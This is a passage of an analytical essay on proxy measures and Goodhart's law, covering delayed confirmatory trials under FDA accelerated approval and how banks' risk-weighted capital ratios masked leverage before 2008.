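Many drugs stay on sale for years without results from their confirmatory trials. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), counted 278 accelerated approvals across all diseases between 1992 and 2021. Of these, 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four of the 35 had trials between five and nearly twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials between 2018 and 2021. Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome separately studied approvals from 2012 to 2021 and found that about half of confirmatory trials were late. They wrote that manufacturers "face few consequences for delays", as HCPLive reported.

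The delays are longer for the less useful drugs. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, which covers cancer approvals from 1992 to 2022, reports that confirmatory trials took a median of 2.34 years when they showed a high clinical benefit and 3.91 years when they did not. This is partly because a large benefit shows up sooner in a trial, but companies' incentives work in the same direction. A company with an effective drug wants regular approval quickly, while one that suspects its drug will fail benefits from delay because it can keep selling the drug until the result arrives.

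### Bevacizumab and Makena

When a confirmatory trial fails, most companies withdraw the drug voluntarily after the FDA asks them to. Kaltenboeck and colleagues found only three cases in which the company appealed.

In 2008 the FDA approved Genentech's bevacizumab (Avastin) for breast cancer that had spread, because it lengthened progression-free survival, although it had not lengthened overall survival. Four later trials did not confirm the benefit, partly because the treatment itself caused more deaths, which offset any gain from controlling the cancer. The FDA announced in late 2010 that it would withdraw approval for this use. Genentech contested the decision at public hearings, and the approval stood for another 11 months until the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, ended it in late 2011. The people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed, who came from drug companies, insurers and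 patient groups, often cited this as a case in which the system worked.

In February 2011, the FDA approved Makena, a hormone injection to prevent premature birth, for women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously given birth too early. In the trial behind the approval, fewer of the treated women gave birth before 37 weeks. The trial did not show fewer deaths or illnesses among the babies, and was not designed to. The FDA considered a later birth reasonably likely to mean a healthier baby, and required a second trial to check.

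The second trial had nearly four times as many patients, and its results came out in 2019. The babies were no healthier, and the drug did not delay birth, whether the cut-off was 32, 35 or 37 weeks. This error differed from the one with the heart drugs, which did suppress irregular beats. The link between later birth and healthier babies may well be sound, but the larger trial did not reproduce the effect on the timing of birth that was the whole basis for the drug's approval.

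The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal on 5 October 2020, and the drug's owner, AMAG, asked for a hearing nine days later. Covis Pharma bought AMAG soon afterwards and took over the case. The FDA did not grant the hearing until August 2021, and held it in October 2022 after a year of disputes over documents and procedure. According to *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023), Covis accepted that the trial had not verified a benefit for babies but blamed the choice of patients. Most of them lived outside the United States, and they were at lower risk than the women in the first trial. Covis proposed to keep selling the drug for a higher-risk group while it studied them further.

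Covis had reanalyzed the failed trial to show that such a group benefited, using a new measure, the time from entering the trial to delivery, capped at 35 weeks. The FDA's staff objected that this measure counted a stillbirth or miscarriage the same as a live birth. They also repeated one of the company's analyses on similar patients in the first trial and did not get the same result.

Many medical organisations supported Covis, as did groups representing minority women, who are more affected by premature birth. Some patients testified that the drug had helped them, and there was no other approved treatment. The advisers were sympathetic but voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not verified the benefit, and 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on sale during another study. Dr Ellenberg, an adviser, accepted that the trials could not prove the drug ineffective, but said that "nobody needs a drug that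 doesn't work". The advisers disagreed about whether withdrawal would help or hinder a new trial. The patient representative said that if Makena stayed on the market, she would get it that way rather than risk being given a placebo in a trial.

In March 2023 Covis agreed to withdraw Makena but asked for time to wind down sales, 21 weeks according to Citeline's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey*. The FDA refused and ended the approval on 6 April. According to BioPharma Dive, the agency concluded in its decision memo that there was too little evidence of effectiveness "to balance any level of risk". The drug had been on sale for 12 years, the last four after the failed trial. Much of the delay came from the FDA's own procedure. The company used its right to a hearing, which took place two years after its request.

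### Does early access save more lives than it costs?

Supporters of accelerated approval argue that waiting for proof also kills people, because patients with a fatal disease may die before the trials finish. Some approvals support this argument. Some antiretroviral drugs for HIV reached patients sooner through this route, as did imatinib, which transformed the treatment of chronic myeloid leukaemia. The FDA granted accelerated approval to the immune therapy pembrolizumab for advanced melanoma in 2014 and converted it to full approval a year later. The drug has significantly improved ten-year survival.

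Two studies have estimated how much life cancer patients gained from accelerated approval. Patterson and colleagues, in a study funded by Johnson & Johnson and summarised on the company's website as *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology*, estimated that about 911,000 patients gained 263,000 years of life (range 148,000 to 368,000) from drugs approved between 2006 and 2022, an average of three and a half months each. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, an academic study by Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), looked only at Medicare, which mainly insures people aged 65 and over. They took 90 uses approved between 2012 and 2020, estimated how many patients received each drug before its conversion or withdrawal, and applied the survival differences from the trials. They estimated that about 179,000 patients gained 76,000 years of life,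 or roughly five months each, a higher average than in the industry-funded study.

The survival gains were very uneven. Three of the 90 approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68 per cent of the total gain. Forty-one produced none, and four shortened patients' lives. Only 45 per cent of the patients received a drug for a use with a proven survival benefit. The 31,000 patients with breast cancer gained 1,648 years of life between them, about 19 days each, and Medicare spent $4.5 million for each year gained.

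Both totals depend on assumptions. Naci and colleagues counted no gain where a drug had no survival data, which may understate the benefit. But where insurance records did not show which use a patient had received a drug for, they assumed it was the one with a survival benefit. They also compared early access with waiting until conversion. Without early sales, trials might have recruited faster and shortened that wait, in which case early access saved fewer years than estimated.

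Even so, the defence largely holds. Early access to cancer drugs added years of life overall, and many of them would have been lost if regulators had always required proof of longer survival first. But this does not justify leaving a drug on sale for years while its trial is overdue. Among the breast cancer approvals, uses with a survival benefit spent an average of 16 months under accelerated approval, compared with 36 months for those without. In an analysis by Naci and colleagues, capping early access at 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, reduced the cost of each year of life gained by about a third. Faster trials would therefore save a good deal of money and spare patients ineffective treatment, while giving up proportionately less of the benefit.

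### The 2022 reform and US policy in 2026

The approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm, finally led to a change in the law. The FDA's advisers voted against regular approval because the evidence that the drug helped patients was too weak. In June 2021 the FDA gave it accelerated approval anyway because it cleared amyloid plaques from the brain. Accelerated approval is meant for drugs whose effect on patients is not yet known, but the FDA already had trial results on patients and turned to a surrogate when those results disappointed. Three advisers resigned, and Congress began an investigation. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, a January 2025 report by the health department's inspector general, reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three. It found that the FDA had approved all three despite objections from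 its own reviewers, its advisers or both.

Congress passed the reform in December 2022. Companies must now report on their confirmatory trials every six months instead of once a year, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawal. Most importantly, the FDA can require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug. Conti (2025), in *For the first time, FDA explains how it plans to implement*, notes that the FDA may use this power "as appropriate", and the agency said in draft guidance in January 2025 that it "generally intends" to. To count as under way, a trial must have a realistic completion date, show evidence of progress towards it, and have started enrolling patients.

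The requirement addresses the problem that patients are less willing to risk a placebo when they can get the drug from their doctor. It also strengthens the FDA's bargaining position. FDA Law Blog's *When Is a Confirmatory Trial Underway or Conducted with Due Diligence* (2025) points out that even under the original rule, the FDA could withdraw a drug if the company did not pursue its trials diligently. But doing so meant taking a drug that might work away from patients already using it. The FDA can now insist on the trial while the company still needs approval, and this timing would matter equally for any provisional permission to resume AI development.

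There is some evidence that starting confirmatory trials before approval speeds up confirmation. For cancer drugs with a trial already running at the time of approval, the median time to regular approval was 2.78 years, against 5.59 years for the rest, according to Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025). The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because companies may have started early with the drugs they had most confidence in. A trial that has begun to enrol patients can also stall, so being under way is itself only a proxy for the timely answer the FDA wants.

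There is little evidence yet that the reform has made much difference. Oncopeptides was the first company to contest a withdrawal under the new procedure, and the case, over its multiple myeloma drug Pepaxto, took seven months. That was much faster than Makena's 30 months, but only four months faster than bevacizumab's 11 under the old rules. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count 25 withdrawals of cancer uses since 2021, compared with six in the previous two decades, but the FDA had begun this effort before Congress passed the reform.

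The FDA has also continued to make exceptions. In September 2025 it gave accelerated approval to elamipretide for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States, although enrolment in the confirmatory trial was not due to begin until early 2026. The drug's maker had planned to pay for the trial by selling a voucher that it would receive on approval. The FDA went further with Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne, granting regular approval for patients who could still walk even though the confirmatory trial had missed its main goal. Treated patients improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and those on placebo by 1.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Several patients later died of acute liver failure. In 2025 the FDA demanded a halt to shipments, but after protests from families it allowed them to resume for patients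 who could walk.

About 200 drugs are now on sale under accelerated approval, and the policy is still changing. In October 2026, the FDA announced a new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs (Jensen, 2026, *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*). By December, the agency again had an acting commissioner, and analysts cited by Gardner (2026) in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* expect no permanent one before President Trump's term ends.

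The 2022 reform also does not cover a larger group of decisions. According to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended an existing drug to new uses based on a surrogate. The duty to confirm a benefit comes with accelerated approval, so it does not apply to these regular approvals.

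## Why did bank capital ratios look healthy before 2008?

In the boom before the 2008 crisis, large banks borrowed more and more against each unit of capital, but the capital ratio that supervisors relied on barely reflected this. Banks could influence the ratio by choosing which assets to hold, whether to record them on their own balance sheets and, eventually, how to calculate their risk. A drug company that seeks approval based on a blood test has less control over its proxy, because it cannot choose how the laboratory runs the test.

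### What bank capital is for

A bank pays for its loans and securities mostly with borrowed money, including deposits. The rest comes from shareholders and is the bank's capital. If a bank owns loans worth 100 and owes 92, its capital is 8. It can lose up to 8 on the loans and still repay everyone it owes.

Without a rule, banks would probably hold too little capital. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) explains that deposit insurance and the prospect of a government rescue encourage banks to borrow more and take more risk than is good for society, because other people pay part of the cost when a bank fails.

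Supervisors can compare capital with assets in two ways:

risk-weighted capital ratio = capital ÷ Σ(wᵢ × Aᵢ)

leverage ratio = capital ÷ ΣAᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the amount of each type of asset and wᵢ is its risk weight, which is low for assets that regulators consider safe. Dividing risk-weighted assets by total assets gives the bank's average risk weight, and so

leverage ratio = risk-weighted capital ratio × average risk weight.

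If a bank's average risk weight falls from 70 to 40 per cent, it can therefore keep its risk-weighted ratio at 8 per cent while its leverage ratio falls from 5.6 to 3.2 per cent. The lower leverage ratio does no harm if the assets have become safer to the same degree.

### From five risk weights to banks' own models

Until 1988 each country had its own capital rules, and governments had reason to fear a race to the bottom as banks competed across borders. That year the Basel Committee, a group of supervisors and central bankers from twelve countries, agreed a common standard. Its *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) required international banks to hold capital of at least 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. The only weights were 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100 per cent. Loans to the governments of rich countries generally had a weight of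 zero, loans to their banks 20 per cent and loans to private companies 100 per cent. Home mortgages had a weight of 50 per cent because losses on them had been very low in most countries.

The Committee had good reasons to prefer risk weights to a leverage ratio. Under a leverage ratio, a bank needs as much capital for a government bond as for a loan to a property speculator, which discourages it from holding safe assets that it can sell quickly. Risk weights also made it easier to count commitments that do not appear on the balance sheet. But the Committee admitted to "broad-brush judgements" in setting the weights, and warned that capital ratios on their own could mislead. It was also generous about what counted as capital. Only half of the 8 per cent had to be shareholders' equity and disclosed reserves. Part of the rest could be subordinated debt, which absorbs losses only when a bank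 goes into liquidation.

In 1996 the Basel Committee added a capital requirement for market risk, the risk of losses when prices move. Banks had asked to use their own models to calculate it, and the Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) set the terms. Each day the bank had to estimate its value-at-risk, the loss it expected to exceed only 1 per cent of the time over ten trading days. Its capital requirement was the previous day's estimate or three times the average of the last sixty days' estimates, whichever was higher.

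Banks complained that multiplying by three was excessive. The Committee kept the multiplier because extreme price movements are more common than many models assume and because the past may be a poor guide to the future. It also saw that a short run of data from a calm period could produce "a very low measure of risk", but required only one year. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, wrote in *Constraining discretion in bank regulation* (2013) that risk weights for trading assets turned out during the crisis to be wrong by factors of up to 50.

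The next revision extended internal models to ordinary lending. With only five weights, a loan to a very strong company needed as much capital as a loan to a weak one, so a bank had an incentive to choose the weak company and charge it more interest. The Basel Committee's *Basel II* (2004) kept the 8 per cent minimum but let banks set the weights from their own assessments of risk. A bank estimated the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and a formula converted the estimate into a risk weight. Supervisors had to approve the models first. The Committee set lower requirements for banks with models than for those without, to encourage banks to invest in better risk management.

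Haldane severely criticizes the result, but he accepts that each step was a sensible response to the problems of its day. He points out that, together, the steps took a large bank from five risk weights to hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, which the bank now calculated itself.

### What 4 of capital can support

Suppose a bank has mortgages worth 100 with a risk weight of 50 per cent, while top-rated mortgage securities have a weight of 20 per cent. These securities are claims on the payments from a large pool of mortgages, and their weight is lower because other investors in the pool take the first losses. The bank could sell its mortgages and buy the securities.

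| | Mortgages | Top-rated mortgage securities |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 250 |
| Risk weight | 50% | 20% |
| Risk-weighted assets | 50 | 50 |
| Capital required at 8% | 4 | 4 |
| Leverage ratio | 4% | 1.6% |
| Loss if assets fall by 2% | 2 | 5 |
| Capital after the loss | 2 | −1 |

The bank meets the requirement exactly in both cases. A 2 per cent loss on the mortgages would wipe out half its capital, while a 2 per cent loss on the securities would make it insolvent. Shareholders still have a reason to favour the switch to securities. If either asset earns half a per cent a year after the cost of borrowing, they make 0.5 on the mortgages and 1.25 on the securities, from the same 4 of capital.

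The risk weights imply that the securities lose only 0.4 times as much as the mortgages per unit held. If that is correct, when the mortgages lose 2 per cent the securities lose 0.8 per cent, and the bank loses 2 whether it holds 100 of mortgages or 250 of securities. The proxy fails when the securities turn out to be nearly as risky as the mortgages. This can happen when house prices fall generally, because the losses can use up the protection that other investors provide in many pools at once.

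### Moving into assets with low weights

The simplest way for a bank to raise its risk-weighted capital ratio is to hold more assets that the rules treat as safer than they are. Jackson, Furfine and colleagues reviewed the evidence on the 1988 accord for the Basel Committee. They also considered banks that stay within one risk-weight band and pick the riskier assets in it.

Under the accord, a bank's promise to lend to a company for more than a year counted at half its value, so a promise of 100 needed 4 of capital. A promise for a year or less needed none. Haldane lists the 364-day credit lines that banks offered in the 2000s among the clearest cases of banks moving into business where the risk weights were wrong, along with the large holdings of zero-weighted government debt they built up in the 1990s.

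Systematic studies give less support to the idea that capital rules push banks into riskier assets. One study cited by Haldane tracked about 100 US banking groups after regulators introduced a leverage ratio in 1981. The banks became riskier on average, but those constrained by the rule changed no more than the rest. A later study of international banks moving to the 1988 accord reached a similar conclusion. In a 2012 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 65 per cent of firms said they were doing some form of "RWA optimisation", meaning work to reduce their risk-weighted assets. However, the survey came after the crisis, and the phrase presumably covers some harmless tidying of records as well as changes to what banks held.

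A low risk weight can also make an asset more dangerous. Behn and colleagues cite the economist Viral Acharya's argument that low weights on mortgage securities attracted so many banks that the securities threatened the whole system. If so, regulators could have measured the securities' past risk accurately and still set the wrong weight.

### Moving assets off the balance sheet and keeping the losses

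The evidence is much stronger for a second method, in which a bank moved assets to a separate company but promised to cover the losses. Banks had long turned loans into securities and sold them to investors. Regulators reasonably reduced the capital requirement for banks that did this, since the investors now bore the risk. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2012), in *Securitization Without Risk Transfer*, studied a form of securitization in which investors bore almost no risk.

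The separate company, called a conduit, bought assets that typically took three to five years to pay out. It financed them by selling commercial paper, a short-term debt that it usually had to repay within 30 days, and sold new paper to repay the old. Investors bought the paper because the sponsoring bank guaranteed repayment.

The capital requirement depended on the kind of guarantee a bank gave investors. A credit guarantee covered investors whatever happened to the assets, and US regulators required as much capital for it as for owning the assets. A liquidity guarantee covered investors only while the assets were not in default, and it required no capital before 2004. Banks wrote liquidity guarantees that protected investors almost as well as credit guarantees, by defining default with a measure that changes slowly, such as a credit rating or the share of borrowers behind on their payments.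 Half of the outstanding commercial paper was due within 28 days, so investors could almost always get their money back before the assets officially defaulted.

Regulators had a chance to stop this. The energy company Enron had hidden debts in similar vehicles, and after it collapsed in 2001, US accounting rule-makers told banks to put conduits back on their balance sheets. But in July 2004 four US banking regulators decided that these assets need not count towards capital requirements. Banks had to hold only a tenth of the usual capital against liquidity guarantees, or $0.80 instead of $8 for every $100 of ordinary company loans. The amount of conduit paper, which had been flat since late 2001 while the accounting review was under way, began to grow again and reached $1.3 trillion in July 2007.

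Acharya and colleagues give several reasons to think that banks were avoiding capital requirements. Large banks with less equity relative to their total assets issued more commercial paper with liquidity guarantees. The link was much weaker for the official risk-weighted ratio, as one would expect if conduits were keeping that ratio up. Types of commercial paper that gave no capital relief showed no such link. Spain and Portugal did not allow the lower capital requirement, and their banks did not sponsor conduits.

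On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the extra interest that conduits paid on overnight borrowing rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Many investors refused to buy new paper, and by December the amount outstanding had fallen to $833 billion. But investors with liquidity guarantees got all their money back, and only 2.5 per cent of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008. The banks bore most of the losses, an estimated $68 billion to $204 billion, assuming that the assets lost 5 to 15 per cent of their value. Citigroup's conduits held $93 billion at the start of 2007, slightly more than the bank's core capital of $90 billion. The Dutch bank ABN Amro's conduits held $68 billion, compared with core capital of $31 billion.

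Acharya and colleagues called avoiding capital rules the main motive for conduits in the 2012 version of their paper, and "an important motive" in the version published in 2013. The later wording is easier to defend, since banks also earned fees and profits from conduits, and a bank that guarantees assets has good reason to check their quality. Whatever the motive, banks kept the risk with almost no capital requirement.

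### Models that understated risk

Once a bank's own risk estimates set its capital requirement, it could benefit by making them a little too low. Germany's introduction of Basel II in 2007 let Behn and colleagues test whether banks did this. Supervisors had to approve each model, so banks moved to the new system one portfolio at a time. For a while, two banks could be lending to the same company and both estimating its chance of default in the coming year, but only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement.

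Banks' estimates of default risk for the same company in the same year were 22 to 29 per cent lower when the estimates affected capital requirements. For a typical borrower, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. The gap was larger at banks that were short of capital. The banks seem to have known that the loans were no safer, because they charged similar or higher interest on them. If the requirements had been based on actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 per cent.

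Banks may have underestimated defaults without deliberately falsifying their estimates. When an existing loan moved to the new system, the bank's estimate did not significantly change, so bankers were not simply rewriting old numbers. But banks underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, on loans they had made in the year after the reform than on loans from the year before. Behn and colleagues call this "akin to Goodhart's law". Supervisors cannot easily verify a loan officer's doubts about a borrower, and a bank has less reason to put those doubts into the model when doing so raises its capital requirement.

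This is the best evidence that banks' models understated risk, but that understatement cannot explain much of how ratios looked before 2008. The data run from 2007 to 2012, and Basel II did not allow internal models for lending until the end of 2006, or the most advanced versions until the end of 2007. Before that, banks could use their own models mainly for trading assets. US banks were still under the 1988 rules when the crisis began.

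Mariathasan and Merrouche (2012), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, covered more countries and a period closer to the years before 2008. They found a marked fall in average risk weights in the run-up to the crisis, and stronger signs of manipulation at banks that adopted Basel II early. In their 2014 version, risk weights at 115 banks in 21 countries fell after supervisors approved the banks' models, after allowing for changes in the mix of assets. The fall was greatest at weakly capitalised banks and where the law gave supervisors little power. But comparing whole banks before and after approval provides weaker evidence than comparing two estimates for the same borrower. In VoxEU's *Capital adequacy and hidden risk*, they describe their work as only a first step towards distinguishing strategic modelling from honest underestimation.

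### Identical portfolios, different capital

Supervisors can test banks' models more directly by giving several banks the same imaginary portfolio and asking how much capital each would hold against it. UK supervisors did this in 2007, 2009 and 2011 for lending to companies, banks and governments. Haldane reports that in 2011 the highest estimate of the same companies' probability of default was 4.9 times the lowest. The highest risk weight was 3.3 times the lowest for lending to companies and 4.3 times for lending to banks. The range had not narrowed since 2007.

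The Basel Committee ran a similar exercise on trading assets with 15 international banks. Even for value-at-risk, the most familiar measure, the highest capital figure was on average about four times the lowest. The banks' figures differed far more for the risk that the issuer of a traded bond would default or lose its credit rating. For one complex portfolio, one bank's model produced a capital figure of $1 and another's produced more than $1,000.

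Honest modellers can reach very different answers because governments and large banks rarely default, which leaves few cases to learn from. The disagreement therefore does not prove manipulation, and the exercises do not show which bank was right. But if three identical banks can report capital ratios of 5, 10 and 20 per cent, as in Haldane's illustration, a supervisor cannot learn much by comparing them. A bank that can choose among several defensible models also has an obvious reason to prefer one that gives a low estimate of risk.

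Capital requirements also differed widely between banks with and without models. At the end of 2011, some large UK banks gave mortgages a risk weight of only 5 per cent. They therefore needed 0.4 of capital for every 100 of mortgages, a tenth of the figure in the worked example. A small bank without a model had to hold at least nine times as much.

### Did banks' assets become safer?

Haldane's best-known figures cover 17 large international banks, including Citigroup, Deutsche Bank and HSBC. Their average risk weight fell from over 70 per cent in 1993 to below 40 per cent at the end of 2011. He considers three explanations: the banks' assets had become about half as risky, the banks had become twice as good at managing risk, or they had gamed the rules.

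The innocent explanations for the fall in average risk weights deserve more credit than Haldane gives them. The 1988 accord was meant to let banks hold safe assets without a penalty, so a bank that responded by buying government bonds would lower its average risk weight and become safer. Regulators also intended part of the later fall, since they set lower requirements for banks that adopted internal models under Basel II.

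Haldane's main evidence against the innocent explanations is that leverage rose as risk weights fell, with a correlation of minus 0.6. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if banks keep their risk-weighted ratios roughly constant, leverage has to rise when the average weight falls, whether or not the assets are safer. The losses in the crisis are better evidence, because they revealed large risks that banks had built up while their risk weights were falling. Haldane adds that credit ratings and the price of insurance against bank default suggested that these banks were at least as risky in 2013 as they had been twenty years earlier, though investors had by then become more nervous about banks in general.

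Nobody has worked out how much of the fall each explanation accounts for, and it can't be worked out from the average for 17 banks. Safer assets may well explain some of the fall, but they don't explain why German banks gave lower risk estimates for the same borrower when those estimates determined their capital requirements, or why Citigroup needed so little capital for $93 billion of assets whose losses it had promised to bear.

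## Would a simpler ratio have given better warning?

A bank cannot improve its leverage ratio by buying assets with low risk weights or by understating risk in a model, because every asset counts in full. Most countries did not regulate this ratio before 2008. After the crisis, researchers used earlier balance sheets to test whether the ratio would have predicted which banks failed.

### What banks reported before they failed

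*The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) examines about 100 banks that had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 later failed, meaning they went into resolution or needed government intervention. The failed banks had reported similar risk-weighted capital ratios to the survivors, but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a statistically significant gap. In a regression, each extra percentage point on the leverage ratio was associated with about 31 per cent lower odds of failure. The risk-weighted ratio had no significant effect, alone or alongside the leverage ratio.

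*Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to 116 banks, 42 of which failed. For each measure, it uses the cut-off that best separated failures from survivors. The last column below shows the share of failed banks that the cut-off flagged minus the share of survivors that it flagged. A perfect measure would score 100 and a useless one zero.

| | Median, failed banks | Median, survivors | Best cut-off | Flagged failures minus false alarms (points) |
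|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 3.46% | 4.69% | 4.15% | 40 |
| Loans ÷ deposits | 1.69 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 34 |
| Risk-weighted capital ratio | 7.89% | 8.34% | 8.72% | 22 |
| Stable funding ÷ funding needed for long-term assets | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.02 | 14 |

The leverage ratio predicted bank failures better than the risk-weighted ratio, but still poorly. Its best cut-off identified 74 per cent of the failures and wrongly flagged 35 per cent of the survivors. Across the whole sample, it would have flagged about 57 banks, of which 31 failed, and missed 11 failures. These figures overstate how well the ratio would have worked in advance, because the researchers chose the cut-off knowing which banks had failed. The ratio would have flagged the Swiss bank UBS, at 1.7 per cent. It would have missed the American bank Wachovia, which had a ratio of 5.6 per cent but also large holdings of subprime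 mortgages that helped to bring it down.

Other capital measures were not much better. Haldane and Madouros compared six of them at 45 banks, using a score that runs from 0, for a measure that predicts failure no better than the overall failure rate does, to 1. The risk-weighted ratio scored 0.02, the leverage ratio 0.18 and the best measure, the stock market value of a bank's equity divided by its assets, 0.22. They point out that the best measure had about ten times the explanatory power of the risk-weighted ratio, but that is mainly because the risk-weighted ratio explained so little.

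Researchers also disagree about how to rank the measures. McKinsey's *A better way to measure bank risk* reports that the best predictor of distress was a risk-weighted ratio that counted only tangible common equity, a strict definition of capital. Risk weights may therefore have seemed to fail partly because capital was defined too loosely. Mariathasan and Merrouche found market values a poor guide, because investors had overpriced the shares of banks that later needed rescue.

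### Why a crude measure can beat a refined one

Haldane and Madouros argue that the leverage ratio won because it was simple. The statistical case for this starts from a standard way to break down a forecaster's errors:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the error that remains when forecasts are averaged over many samples. Variance measures how much the forecast changes from one sample to the next. A refined model usually has less bias, but it requires more estimates from the same data, which adds variance.

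Suppose that 1 per cent of a bank's loans default in a normal year and 11 per cent in a bad one, and that each year has a one-in-ten chance of being bad. The long-run average is 2 per cent. A model that averages the last five years has no bias, but it gives 1 per cent if none of those years was bad, 3 per cent if one was and 5 per cent if two were, so it is always wrong by at least a percentage point. A regulator who assumes 1.5 per cent is always too low, but only by half a point. The model also gives its lowest estimate after five normal years, when a bank may have been lending most freely.

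Aikman and colleagues ran a more realistic version using corporate default rates from 1920 to 2011. They gave the simulated model five years of data, the minimum under Basel II. Losses on a typical loan portfolio exceeded the required capital ten times as often as the rules intended. Losses never exceeded the capital required under fixed risk weights, but those weights required about 50% more capital. When the researchers scaled the weights down to require the same capital as the model, the weights still did better. The model needed roughly 20 years of data to perform as intended. The model did better on the riskiest loans, for which fixed weights set capital far too low.

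This is a good argument against letting banks calculate their own capital requirements from short runs of data, but a weaker explanation of what happened in 2006. Aikman and colleagues note that the risk-weighted ratios in their data still used the fixed weights of 1988. Apart from the models for trading assets, the rules had little complexity that could have caused the problem. But the fixed weights could still be wrong, and banks had had 18 years to find the errors.

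### Did banks hide risk as the crisis approached?

Mariathasan and Merrouche suspected that banks' behaviour made the risk-weighted measure worse. Their sample covered 589 banks in 16 countries, 178 of which went bankrupt or were recapitalised with public money, nationalised or forced to merge between 2007 and 2010. They concluded that the leverage ratio predicted failure better than a risk-weighted measure when the risk of a crisis was high, but worse when it was low.

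That conclusion is narrower than it sounds. "Low" refers to balance sheets from the end of 2005 and "high" to those from the end of 2006. The risk-weighted measure is the average risk weight, not the capital ratio that regulators enforced. In the 2005 data, banks with higher average risk weights were more likely to fail later, while the leverage ratio did not predict failure. In the 2006 data, the leverage ratio predicted failure and the average risk weight did not.

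The reversal appeared in countries that adopted Basel II early. In the United States, Japan and South Korea, which adopted it late, both measures predicted failure in both years. Mariathasan and Merrouche infer that banks with more freedom over their risk weights used it to look safer as trouble approached. That is plausible, but Basel II had barely begun by the end of 2006. Two consecutive years before a single crisis are also weak evidence for a rule about calm and stressed periods. Among banks with more than $50 billion of assets, neither measure predicted failure in either year. This conflicts with the result for large banks in Haldane and Madouros, perhaps partly because the two teams defined failure differently.

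### Simplicity or freedom from regulation?

The leverage ratio may have done well simply because few regulators had used it. Kay explicitly gives this explanation, saying that the risk-weighted ratio became less reliable because it was a regulatory target, while the leverage ratio was not a target. If so, a regulator who adopts the leverage ratio because of its record will make it less reliable.

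The two explanations lead to different predictions. If simplicity matters, the leverage ratio should predict failure well at complex banks whether or not anyone regulates it. If being a regulatory target matters, the ratio should predict worse where a rule already applied. *Leverage and Risk-Weighted Capital Requirements* dates the US leverage rule to 1981 and the Canadian one to 1982, so North American banks provide a test of the two explanations.

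Some of the evidence supports the view that a ratio gives worse warning once regulators make it a target. When Haldane and Madouros examined about 8,500 mostly small US banks, of which 442 failed, the ranking reversed: the risk-weighted ratio was a significant predictor of failure and the leverage ratio was not. They suggested that the US leverage rule might have pushed banks into riskier assets, which the risk-weighted ratio would pick up. Alternatively, risk weights might work better for small, simple banks.

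Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021), in *The more the merrier?*, came closer to separating these possibilities because all 76 banks in their sample were large. The risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor in North America, and the leverage ratio was better elsewhere. Buckmann and colleagues call this consistent with Goodhart's law but accept that the regions may have faced different risks. Dividing 76 banks between two regions also leaves few failures to compare.

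Other American studies suggest the opposite. Yang (2016), in *Predicting bank failures*, analysed 417 US bank failures between 2008 and 2012, when the leverage rule was already in force. The leverage ratio predicted the failure of large banks better than the risk-weighted ratio did, and both helped predict the failure of smaller banks. According to Yang's review, Mayes and Stremmel (2014), in *The Effectiveness of Capital Adequacy Measures in Predicting Bank Distress*, also found that the leverage ratio predicted distress slightly better among US banks from 1992 to 2012. Estrella, Park and Peristiani, in *Capital ratios as predictors of bank failure*, used US data from 1988 to 1993, when the leverage rule was several years old and the risk-weighted rule was new. The leverage ratio predicted failure just as well over one or two years, though the risk-weighted ratio did better over longer periods.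 If becoming a regulatory target makes a ratio a worse predictor, the damage to the leverage ratio should have been clearer by then.

A regulated ratio can also lose predictive power because the rule works. If banks with leverage ratios below 4 per cent often fail and the rest rarely do, a rule that raises every bank to 4 per cent will prevent many failures, and the remaining differences between banks will predict very little. The ratio would then look like a poor indicator even though no bank had gamed it. Canada may be an example. Tiff Macklem of the Bank of Canada told parliament that the country's limit on bank assets, 20 times capital, had made it unattractive for banks to buy large amounts of subprime mortgage securities, according to openparliament.ca (2014). He also credited good risk management.

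No study settles the question. A convincing test would follow the same banks before and after a leverage rule, along with similar banks the rule did not cover, and would need enough failures in both periods to compare. For now, whether a ratio was a regulatory target is a reasonable partial explanation for how well it warned of failure, but the American evidence is too mixed to treat it as the main one.

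### A second constraint and a floor

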